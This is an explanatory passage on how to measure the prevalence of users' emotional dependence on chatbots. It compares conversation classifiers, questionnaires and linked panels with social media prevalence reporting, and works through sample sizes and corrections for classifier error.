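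Moore and colleagues give much more detail. They studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and whose logs all contained signs of delusion. A language model labelled every message for 28 behaviours by the user or the chatbot. To test it, three people independently labelled each of 560 messages. Kappa was 0.61 among the people and 0.57 between the model and the people's majority view. Both varied a lot from one behaviour to another:

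| What the user's message expresses | Kappa among three people | Kappa between the model and their majority |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Platonic affinity with the chatbot | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Romantic interest in the chatbot | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Each row comes from only 20 messages, so the values are rough, but the pattern makes sense. People can usually recognise when someone says they are alone or want to die. They disagree more about whether a message expresses a bond with the chatbot, and counting emotional dependence requires that judgement.

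The measured rate of a behaviour can depend heavily on how many people have to agree that a message shows it. Half of the 560 test messages were random picks, ten for each behaviour. All three people saw the behaviour in 13 of these 280 messages (5%), at least two saw it in 25 (9%), and at least one saw it in 47 (17%). Yet the three were unanimous on 88% of the random messages, because most messages plainly don't show the behaviour. Agreement can therefore be high even when the rate is very uncertain.

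Disagreement between raters matters less for a trend if the raters and the rule for combining their labels stay the same, because a strict rater will probably be strict both times. If a developer in spring counted every conversation that at least one rater flagged, but in autumn counted only those that most raters flagged, its rate could fall by almost half with no change in the conversations. Changing the raters could have a similar effect even if the rule stayed the same. To check for this, the developer could ask its current raters to label a mix of old and new conversations without telling them the dates.

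### Asking people directly

A questionnaire can cover what a transcript leaves out, such as sleep, friends and attempts to stop. Researchers have developed several for dependence on AI:

- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, wrote 20 items for Chinese college students, covering loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, use to change one's mood, and negative effects.
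- *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* uses a 22-item scale with separate scores for emotional dependence and loss of control. One of its items is about trying to cut down on AI and always slipping back before long.
- *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses an eight-item scale that covers excessive trust, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without a chatbot.

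The eight-item scale has no clinical cut-off, so it gives each person a score but doesn't classify anyone as dependent. A developer could use it to show that the average score had fallen. To report a prevalence, the developer would have to choose a cut-off, and should do so before seeing the results. The 22-item scale also has items about handing over academic work, so its total score could fall because students wrote more of their own essays.

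Fang and colleagues, also from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, used questionnaires in a four-week trial. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Each person had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured emotional dependence with a scale from 1 to 5 that psychologists had developed for dependence on other people.

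People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial more dependent, lonelier and less sociable. This does not prove that longer use caused the dependence, because people decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the minimum, and those already prone to dependence may have chosen to talk more. The researchers did assign voices and topics at random. With the same amount of use, voice users ended less dependent than text users. People assigned personal topics also ended less dependent than people who chose their own topics, which is further reason not to treat intimate conversation as a symptom of dependence.

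The trial also has limits as a study of serious dependence. The average person used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and the average dependence score after the first week was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers did not measure dependence before then, so they could not see any change during that week. They also had no group without a chatbot, so they could not rule out the holidays as the reason loneliness and socialising both fell slightly overall.

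In the study by Fang and colleagues, people who began with high dependence scores tended to have lower ones at the end. The researchers note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. If a developer surveyed only its most attached users, changed its model and surveyed them again, it would probably find lower scores even if the change had no effect.

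### Do logs match what people report?

Phang and colleagues compared ChatGPT users' conversations with their survey answers. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, and 4,076 people answered a short pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website. About 400 survey respondents had enough English conversations to analyse. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, for example by expressing affection or seeking support.

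This supports using classifiers to study affection, but friendship and dependence are different. The trial offers a more direct test because its participants had answered a dependence questionnaire. People who reported more loneliness at the start later showed more emotional signs in their conversations. Phang and colleagues did not find a similar pattern for people who reported more emotional dependence. The test was not very sensitive, since most people had low dependence scores and many had to talk about assigned topics. Even so, the result does not support the idea that a developer can identify dependence from a conversation log.

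Results from Character.AI users suggest that people's descriptions of their own chatbot use also vary with the question. When Zhang and colleagues asked users for their main reason for using chatbots, 12% chose companionship. When the same people described their chatbot relationship in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the 237 who shared their conversations, 93% had at least one that the researchers' classifier counted as companionship. The last figure is high partly because one such conversation was enough for a user to be counted, and people who share their conversations may differ from those who refuse.

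### What population surveys add

Surveys of the general public don't need a developer's cooperation, and they can reach people who have stopped using a chatbot. Most existing surveys cover how people use chatbots, not whether they are dependent, and differences in wording make them hard to compare. Moore and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship. Nguyen and colleagues cite a more recent figure of 4% for American adults who use chatbots for companionship. The gap is probably due to wording, since people who tried it once could say yes to the earlier question but not to the later one. On a chart, it would look like a fall of three quarters.

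Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support also depend on who is surveyed. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a figure that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who had used generative AI turned to it for help with their mental health, as did almost half of those in severe distress. Gawel's percentages exclude people who have never used generative AI, so they would be higher even if both surveys had asked the same question.

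A survey that put the same questions to a new random sample every year would avoid these problems, but it would still rely on self-report. Some people are ashamed of their attachment, some don't recognise it, and the most absorbed may not answer surveys. The sample would also have to be large to measure rare harms. A survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users would include only one or two whom OpenAI counts as showing emotional reliance in a given week.

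### A panel of consenting users

A developer that has only transcripts can claim that users express attachment less often. If it also repeats a questionnaire among random samples of users, it can claim that fewer people report feeling dependent. Public surveys can support a claim about how many people turn to chatbots for comfort. To show that a fall in flagged conversations means fewer people are dependent, a developer needs transcripts and questionnaire answers from the same users.

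A linked panel would provide both. The developer would invite a random sample of users, ask for their consent, give them the same questionnaire every month or two, and link their answers to the classifier's labels for their conversations. It would also keep surveying people who stopped using the chatbot. Because the panel follows individuals, it could measure incidence and recovery as well as prevalence.

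The main difficulty is keeping people in the panel. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) answered, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Suppose 50 people in a panel of 1,000 are dependent, and 370 people answer a year later, including only 10 of the 50. Measured prevalence drops from 5% to 2.7% even if nobody has recovered. The study corrected for dropout statistically, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who left. Consent causes a similar problem at the start, since people who let a company study their conversations may be less troubled than those who refuse.

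Even an imperfect panel could expose a misleading decline. Suppose 100 people in a panel of 10,000 report being dependent, and the classifier has flagged 30 of them. The developer then retrains its model to respond less warmly to declarations of love. Six months later, the classifier flags only 15 of the 100, but all 100 still report being dependent. Dependence would seem to have halved to anyone who looked only at the logs, when some people had just stopped telling the chatbot they loved it.

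## How do social media companies publish prevalence, and what carries over to chatbots?

Facebook and YouTube have published the prevalence of rule-breaking content for years, so readers can compare each new figure with older ones, which they can't yet do for ChatGPT or Claude. Chatbot developers could use much of the same method. But Facebook's and YouTube's figures show that a trend can be hard to interpret even when a company publishes regularly and explains its numbers.

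### From a sample of views to a rate

The method Facebook (2019) described starts with a sample of views. A view is one person seeing one piece of content once. Reviewers judge whether the content in each sampled view breaks the platform's rules, and the prevalence is the share of views in which it does. If 9 of 10,000 sampled views show content that breaks the rules, the prevalence is 0.09%.

A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Facebook considers this a strength, because a post does harm by being seen. It compares the method to air-quality monitoring, in which regulators estimate the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. Pinterest also measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, and it uses language models to label the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content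 with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's method.

Facebook gave four reasons why people see harmful content. It may find a post only after people have seen it, take time to review it, review it and wrongly leave it up, or never find it. A sample of views covers all four cases, while a list of removed posts leaves out those the company missed or wrongly left up.

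Meta's *Sharing results* (2024) lists four other measures that Facebook's parent company publishes: how much content it acted on, what share of that it found before anyone reported it, how much people appealed, and how much it restored. These measure enforcement. The number of removals goes up when a company gets better at finding bad posts, but also when people post more of them. The share found before anyone reported it doesn't measure what users see either, since a company could reach 100% by ignoring every user report. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, wrote that this share had risen from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech, but acknowledged that it doesn't cover what Facebook misses.

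The number of user reports depends on how easy it is to report something. Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's work on protecting users until 2015, told a US Senate subcommittee that his team had redesigned the questions Facebook put to teenagers who asked for help with problems such as bullying (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the questions rose from 11% to 82%. If the same number of teenagers had started the questions before and after the redesign, Facebook would have received more than seven times as many complete answers without any change in how often teenagers were bullied.

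### Two long series

Facebook published its first enforcement report in May 2018 (Rosen, 2018, *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time*). The report estimated prevalence for only some kinds of content. A year later, Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) estimated 11 to 14 views per 10,000 for nudity and sexual activity, and 25 per 10,000 for violent and graphic content. Terrorism and child sexual exploitation were too rare to measure with the standard method. Rosen, responding to press reports based on leaked documents, said that by October 2021 hate speech made up 0.05% of views, down by almost half in three quarters.

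YouTube's measure of prevalence is the Violative View Rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. The company had tracked the rate since 2017 and began publishing it in 2021, along with the earlier figures. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reported that the rate had fallen by over 70% in three years, to between 0.16% and 0.18%. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, it was between 0.08% and 0.09% in the last quarter of 2024.

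YouTube released figures for earlier periods too, so readers could see a trend from the first day. A chatbot developer that has measured dependence privately could do the same. However, YouTube started publishing when it had a large fall to report, and a company whose rate had risen might not have published it. A developer's figures are therefore more informative if it commits to publishing them before it knows which way the rate is moving.

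Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company would move from quarterly to half-yearly reports in 2026 to match the timing of reports that EU law requires. The half-yearly reports still give figures for each quarter, so readers lose little detail, but they have to wait longer to learn of a rise. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, said that the company had begun to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The YouTube figure on the front page of Google's *Transparency Center* is still a count of removals, more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025.

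### Why the rates move

When Facebook launched its first report, its head of analytics, Alex Schultz, told reporters that the company should "be good at explaining to you why they [the figures] have moved" (Frier, 2018, *Facebook Axed 583 Million Fake Accounts, Enforcing Standards*). The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook has since changed a lot. The figures below come from Facebook's 2019 update, Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta's March 2026 report, and its latest, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

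| Period | Violent or graphic views per 10,000 | Meta's explanation for the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in May 2019 | 25 | |
| End of 2024 | 6 to 7 | |
| First quarter of 2025 | 9 | More sharing of such content, and efforts to remove less by mistake |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 19 to 20 | Largely reviewer training and workflows |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 15 to 16 | Adjustments to detection technology |
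| Second quarter of 2026 | 20 to 21 | Real-world events |

The whole series shows that the rate of violent content about tripled in the eighteen months after the end of 2024, although the first and last figures alone would suggest a fall of about a fifth. At least part of that rise was real. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed a further increase that spring to its efforts to make fewer mistaken removals. But in the third quarter it changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the sampled views. Meta did not publish how much of the rise came from each cause, so users may have seen three times as much violent content, or perhaps only twice as much.

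In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta attributed a rise in violent content to better-trained reviewers. It later gave similar explanations for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram in three consecutive quarters. It wrote that the rate "appeared to increase" in the second quarter of 2025 because its measurement had improved, and that users had not seen more of this content. It attributed a third-quarter rise largely to reviewer training and workflows, and gave the same reason when the rate went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the fourth quarter. Reviewers may well have kept getting better at spotting violations. If so, the earlier rates were too low, and readers can't tell by how much unless Meta has its current reviewers relabel an old sample.

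If a social media company uses the same AI model to find violating posts and to measure their prevalence, the posts the model fails to recognise stay up and also go uncounted. Chatbot developers already have this problem. Meta reported that nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credited language models that had closed gaps in its enforcement. Meta did not say in its summary of the report whether language models also labelled the views it sampled to measure prevalence.

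Suppose that 100 views in a sample break the rules and that human reviewers find all of them. A language model would recognise only 80. The company uses the model to remove posts, which prevents 50 of those 80 views in the next sample. Fifty rule-breaking views remain, including the 20 that the model can't recognise. Human reviewers would measure a fall of 50%. If the company also uses the model to label the new sample, it will count only 30 and report a fall of 70%. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by using the same model to detect distressed users during a chat and to count them afterwards.

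Google publishes a list of changes to YouTube's figures, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. In an entry for June 2025, Google wrote that it had tightened its rules on online gambling in the first quarter, which had caused "a slight increase" in the Violative View Rate. The rate now included videos that YouTube used to allow, and without that entry a reader might have thought that YouTube had become worse at enforcing its rules. In another entry, Google put revised figures next to the originals because a software fault had left about 51 million comments out of its removal count for the third quarter of 2023.

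The list has no entries between June 2020 and September 2022, a period that includes the steepest proportional fall in the series. The Violative View Rate halved between the second and third quarters of 2021, from 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%. YouTube may have improved its enforcement that summer, changed its method, or both. Google writes that it keeps improving the method and that its chart uses the method current for each period, so older points appear to come from older methods. Google also didn't quantify the effect of the gambling rules, so readers can't subtract it.

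Meta set itself a stricter standard for corrections in *Getting better at measurement* (2022). It committed to describing each error, naming the figures and periods affected, and correcting the older data where feasible. The page also mentions outside reviews of Meta's metrics. A company should treat a change of method like an error and publish its date, its reason and the rate under both methods, because outsiders can't reconstruct these later.

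### Whose rules define the harm

A company that measures prevalence this way counts only what its own rules forbid. If it relaxes a rule, some posts stop counting even though people still see them. In January 2025, Meta announced steps to allow more speech on its platforms. It then reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved mistaken removals in the United States while prevalence remained largely unchanged in most areas. Wherever Meta had relaxed a rule, users could have seen more of what it used to forbid even though the rate did not change.

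Bejar's objection is broader. He testified that well over 90% of the problems people reported to Facebook broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers described as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to his team. A photo of a party can hurt a classmate who wasn't invited, and a reviewer who doesn't know her will correctly label it as allowed. Bejar told the senators that "the company was grading its own homework", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles*.

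He preferred to ask users. His team at Instagram ran a recurring survey about the previous seven days, called BEEF, short for "Bad Emotional Experience Feedback" according to The Record. It found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in that week and 21.8% had been the target of bullying. Among users in general, 51% had had a bad experience. Only 1% of them reported the content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down, so about one in 5,000 users who had a bad experience saw the content removed.

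Outsiders can also run such surveys. The USC Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) uses a nationally representative panel of American adults, with 1,965 people in the first wave. The researchers asked users of each service whether, in the past 28 days, they had seen anything there they considered bad for the world, such as misleading, hateful or needlessly divisive content. In early 2023, 31.3% of Twitter users and 27.7% of Facebook users said yes. Motyl reports in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years Since Launching the Social Media* that the figures were 33% and 25% by January 2025, and that neither change was statistically significant.

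These percentages are hundreds of times higher than Meta's. One reason is that people object to much that Meta allows. Another is that these are percentages of users, while Meta reports percentages of views, and a small percentage of views can reach most users. Suppose each user sees 200 posts a day, or 5,600 in 28 days, and 0.05% of them contain hate speech. Each user then sees 2.8 such posts on average. If those posts are spread randomly across users, 94% of users will see at least one within the 28 days.

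The same 0.05% could also mean that 99% of users see no hate speech while the remaining 1% see it in one view in twenty. A rate per view can't distinguish the two cases. This matters a lot for emotional dependence, which probably affects a small share of users who have a large share of the conversations.

Surveys also have faults. Instagram's researchers first put the share of young teenagers who had received unwanted advances at 24.4%, then revised it to 13%. Bejar did not explain the revision in his testimony, but on a chart it would look as if unwanted advances had fallen by nearly half. People may also blame a platform for events outside it. In *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*, an analysis of the Neely data, users of Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, often described learning about crimes near their homes. People surveyed repeatedly may learn that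 a "yes" brings more questions and start answering "no". According to the analysis, this is unlikely, because reports of bad experiences fell on some platforms but not on others.

Early declines in a survey may not last either. After one year, the share of users reporting a personal bad experience had fallen significantly on Nextdoor, Reddit, TikTok and Facebook, by 21% to 37%. After almost two years, only Nextdoor had a statistically significant fall from the first wave. If the survey had ended after one year, Facebook could still be citing it as independent evidence of improvement.

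Courts have begun to consider the gap between what a company publishes and what it knows. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about risks to children and ordered it to pay $375 million (TheWrap, *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*). Meta said it would appeal. One allegation before the jury, according to CBS News, was that Meta had failed to disclose what it knew about how common content on teenage suicide was.

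### From posts to conversations

A post can reach a million people, and removing it early prevents most of those views. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who has read it before anyone else could judge it, so the developer has to reduce harm by changing future answers. The developer can still publish enforcement counts, such as how often the chatbot suggested a crisis line or reminded someone to take a break. These have the same weakness as removal counts. Twice as many crisis-line suggestions could mean that twice as many people were in danger, or that the developer had made the trigger more sensitive.

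Outsiders can look at a public post and dispute whether Facebook should count it, but they can't do this with a private chat unless the user donates it. Having employees read private chats is also more intrusive than having them review public posts, which gives developers a reason to leave the labelling to language models. Human checks of those labels are especially valuable for chatbots, but also harder to carry out.

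The chatbot also writes half of the conversation, whereas on Facebook somebody else writes the post and the company influences who sees it. In a chat, a reviewer has to judge both what the user's messages reveal and whether the model's answer was acceptable. Only the answer can break a rule, since a woman who writes that the chatbot is her only friend has done nothing wrong. The closest equivalent to Facebook's prevalence is therefore the undesired-response rate. A developer that published only this rate would be open to the criticism that Bejar makes of Meta. If OpenAI decided that adults may have romantic conversations with ChatGPT, answers that its reviewers used to reject would become acceptable, and the rate could fall immediately.

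Retraining a chatbot can change what attached users write to it, as well as what it writes to them. Facebook, by contrast, can change which posts it recommends without changing any existing post.

Harm that accumulates is the hardest to fit into the method. Schultz (2018), in *Hard Questions*, gave Facebook's "conceptual formula":

total impact = views of violating content × impact of violating content per view

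Facebook measured views but did not try to quantify their impact, because it could not say how much worse one kind of content is than another. For chats, the formula itself is doubtful. A man might talk to a chatbot for three hours every evening and get a kind, sensible answer each time. No answer breaks a rule, so the formula gives a total impact of zero, even if after two months he has stopped calling his sister and going to football practice. The harm would come from the repetition, so a reviewer who judges one answer at a time would miss it.

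Chatbot developers should therefore keep the probability sample but draw people instead of messages. Facebook is right to let a popular post enter its sample more often, because it is measuring views. If a developer samples messages the same way, heavy users will dominate the sample. Suppose 990 people each send a chatbot 10 messages a week and another 10 people each send 1,000. Those 10 write about half of all the messages. If five of them are emotionally dependent and nobody else is, 0.5% of users are dependent, but about a quarter of the sampled messages will come from those five. The developer could correct for this with weights, or give every user the same chance of selection and then examine several weeks of each selected user's conversations.

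Sampling from all users, not only those who complain or leave feedback, matters as much for chatbots as for posts. Anthropic's year-long trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so it has some of the weaknesses of a count of user reports. Bejar wanted social media companies to survey a representative sample of teenagers every quarter about harm in the past seven days, and to publish the results by age and by the part of the service where the harm occurred. A chatbot developer could do the same by asking users whether they had slept less, cancelled plans or tried to cut down their use, and publishing the answers separately for voice and text.

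Social media companies' publishing habits need the least adaptation. A chatbot developer could report on fixed dates, give a range for each estimate, as YouTube does, and keep a list of changes. The list would have to be longer than YouTube's, covering changes to the definition, the classifier and the reviewers' training, as well as new models, voices and memory features, which could alter what users write.

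## How do small samples and classifier error distort the rate of a rare harm?

Even if a developer samples its users at random and publishes on fixed dates, it can report a decline that never happened. The later sample may contain fewer cases by chance, or the classifier may make different mistakes in it. Both problems get worse as the harm gets rarer. OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the numbers it reports.

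### How large a sample has to be

If 0.03% of messages show signs of emotional reliance, as OpenAI estimated, a developer that checks 100,000 random messages with a perfect classifier should expect to find about 30 cases. The standard deviation of a rare event's count is roughly the square root of the expected count, here about 5.5. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected count, which here means between 19 and 41 cases, a margin of plus or minus 36%. If the developer found 36 cases in spring and 26 in autumn, it could announce a fall of 28% even though the true rate had not changed.

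The minimum detectable effect is the smallest change that a measurement of a given size would reliably notice. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 20%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If it checks n messages in each period and the starting rate is p, it expects n × p cases before the fall and 0.8 × n × p after it. The difference is 0.2 × n × p, and the standard deviation of that difference is the square root of 1.8 × n × p. The difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, which is 1.96 to rule out chance plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of success:

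0.2 × n × p = 2.8 × √(1.8 × n × p)

n × p = 2.8² × 1.8 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 353

n ≈ 353 ÷ p

However rare the harm is, the developer needs a first sample with about 353 cases in it. The same calculation for other falls gives these sample sizes for each period:

| Fall to detect | Cases expected in the first period | Users needed at a rate of 0.15% | Messages needed at a rate of 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 31,000 | 157,000 |
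| 20% | 353 | 235,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10% | 1,490 | 990,000 | 5 million |

A company with 900 million weekly users can easily run a classifier on samples of this size, but it can't easily have experts read them. If a clinician needed five minutes per user, reviewing 235,000 users would take almost 20,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about eleven people. The company would have to repeat the review for the second period.

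The calculation also wrongly treats messages from the same person as independent. If three people each wrote ten of the 30 messages that show signs of reliance, the count would fall by a third when one of them went on holiday. Sampling users instead of messages avoids this problem.

A developer that tracks many harms will also find some changes by chance. If it compares the rates of 20 harms between two periods, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it will find about one statistically significant change on average even if no rate has changed.

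### How Pinterest finds more cases

Dobi and colleagues describe Pinterest's system, the fullest public design for measuring rare content with language models. To avoid wasting most of its labels on harmless posts, Pinterest draws a daily random sample in which a post's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking post some chance of selection. Pinterest then corrects for the uneven sampling. If one post was ten times as likely to be selected as another with the same number of views, it counts a tenth as much in the estimate.

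Pinterest uses the risk score to choose which posts to label, not to decide the label, so it can still count posts that its safety models miss. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less accurate in a simulation, the estimated prevalence stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the margin of error grew by 63%.

Over a year of daily use in three policy areas, this sampling found 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking posts as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In another simulation, the setting that relied on it most produced a sample in which a fifth of posts broke the rules, but the margin of error was almost three times as wide as at the recommended setting. This happened because a few posts that had been very unlikely to enter the sample were weighted so heavily that they dominated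 the result.

At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled posts using instructions that policy experts have reviewed. Before launching a measure, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers and tests the model on a gold set, which is a set of posts labelled by experts. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest retests the model on updated gold sets. If the rate moves by more than the minimum detectable effect, the system alerts an employee, the model labels the same posts again, and experts check the ones that affected the estimate most. This process costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

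Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5.0% to 6.5% from one week to another, using between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day depending on the policy area. They consider the formula behind these figures a best case because it assumes errors on different days are unrelated. In many areas, inconsistent labels and changes in what people post cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, and a larger sample doesn't reduce either.

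A chatbot developer also can't assume that it would match those figures. With simple random sampling and perfect labels, 10,000 labels a day would reveal a 5% change between two weeks only if about 8% of the sampled items broke the rules. At a rate of 0.15%, the same number of labels would reliably reveal only a fall of about 35%. Pinterest may do better because its sampling is so efficient or because the content it measures is more common than emotional dependence. Readers can't tell how much each contributes, because Pinterest keeps its prevalence rates confidential.

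### What classifier errors do to the rate

All of this still assumes that the labels are right. With a real classifier, the share of users flagged depends on its recall and false positive rate as well as on the true rate:

apparent rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.15% of users are emotionally dependent, the apparent rate is about 0.22% (0.8 × 0.15% + 0.1% × 99.85%). The table shows the counts for 100,000 users and three changes that could happen by the following year.

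| | Dependent users | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 150 | 120 | 100 | 220 | |
| The harm halves | 75 | 60 | 100 | 160 | −27% |
| The false positive rate halves | 150 | 120 | 50 | 170 | −23% |
| Recall halves | 150 | 60 | 100 | 160 | −27% |

If half of the dependent users recover, the flagged total falls by only 27%, because the 100 wrongly flagged users are still there. If nobody recovers but the classifier wrongly flags half as many users, the total falls by 23%, which looks nearly the same. If the classifier's recall halves, so that it catches 60 dependent users instead of 120, the total is exactly what it would be if the harm had halved. This could happen if retraining led attached users to stop telling the chatbot they loved it. A larger sample would measure the flagged total more precisely but would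 not show why it had changed.

When a harm is rare, false positives usually distort its measured rate more than missed cases do. Missing 20% of true cases can lower the rate by at most 20%, but wrongly flagging a tiny share of unharmed users can double it. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, with a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the measured rate is 90% too high. Pinterest therefore writes its model's instructions to keep false positives low, and treats sudden increases as suspect until experts check them.

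### Correcting for known errors

If a developer knows its classifier's error rates, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (apparent rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the running example, this gives (0.22% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%), or 0.15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction when language models grade other models' answers, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the error rates.

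OpenAI's 0.15% figure for emotional reliance can't be corrected for classifier error, because the company published no error rates. If its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true rate is about 0.06%. If the recall is 50% and the false positive rate is 0.01%, the true rate is 0.28%, more than four times as high. Either pair of error rates would be respectable for such a difficult judgement.

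Corrections in real studies can be just as large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) used a language model to look for signs of four problems in almost 3,000 incident logs from a British police force. The model found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents. They then reviewed 250 passages themselves, worked out how often each kind of label was wrong, and corrected the rate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%. The rate for homelessness fell from 9.7% to 2.9%. The model often mistook a stay in a hotel or hospital for homelessness, and it confused drinking with drug use. Although these problems were far more common than emotional dependence seems to be among ChatGPT users, the raw rates were still roughly two to three times the corrected ones.

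A corrected rate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. Suppose the developer estimates its false positive rate by having experts check 10,000 harmless users, and the classifier has wrongly flagged ten of them. The estimate is 0.1%, but because of chance the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected rate of dependence could then be anywhere from under 0.05% to over 0.2%. Dobi and colleagues similarly conclude that correcting the rate of a rare violation on Pinterest requires people to check a great many harmless posts.

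Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards, but corrects it once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or once the model's bias is large enough to be mistaken for a real change. In the running example, the false positive rate is nearly half of the measured rate, so by Pinterest's standard a chatbot developer in that position should always apply the correction.

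Correcting for classifier error can also produce a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In a test, its classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%. If the classifier flagged less than 3.2% of the pairs in a larger set, the corrected rate would be negative, so the researchers reported zero instead. A chatbot developer with a test that small would get zero for any harm near 0.15%, even if some users were dependent.

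When a classifier flags nothing, the correction formula gives a rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. The researchers rightly say that a reader who knows only that the check flagged nothing can't put any limit on the number of defects.

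The failure was more extreme than most classifiers' would be, because the check could fail a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, but its cause is still relevant to measuring emotional dependence. A language model that also graded the conversations often described problems in its notes, but its scoring form had only three categories, and it filed 113 of 114 notes about mishandled orders under "brand voice". A model grading chats for attachment could detect that someone has given up football practice and have no category in which to count it. The automated grading also did worst on ordering problems that developed over several turns, as dependence does.

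### When the errors change between two dates

A developer that measures its error rates once and reuses them every year can exaggerate a false decline. In the running example, suppose that the false positive rate halves, nobody's dependence changes, and the flagged share falls from 0.22% to 0.17%, a drop of 23%. If the developer corrects both figures with the old error rates, it will report a fall from 0.15% to 0.0875%, or 42%, which is almost twice as large as the uncorrected drop.

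Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain why two analysts can draw different conclusions from the same flagged totals. They had people label a set of social media comments from August 2021, then used a classifier to estimate how common toxic comments were in each week of 2022. Any such estimate depends on what the analyst assumes has stayed the same since the labelling. One analyst might assume that the classifier's recall and false positive rate have not changed. Another might assume that flagged and unflagged comments are each as likely to be toxic as they were before.

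The choice of assumption matters a great deal when the harm is rare. Suppose the flagged total in the running example falls from 220 to 160 per 100,000 users. An analyst who assumes constant recall and a constant false positive rate will conclude that dependent users fell from 150 to 75, or by 50%. An analyst who assumes that 55% of flagged users are still true cases, and that the unflagged users still include about 30, will get 117, a fall of 22%. In general, as Wu and Resnick explain, assuming constant error rates amplifies a change in the flagged share, while the alternative assumption shrinks it. A more accurate classifier brings the two estimates closer together.

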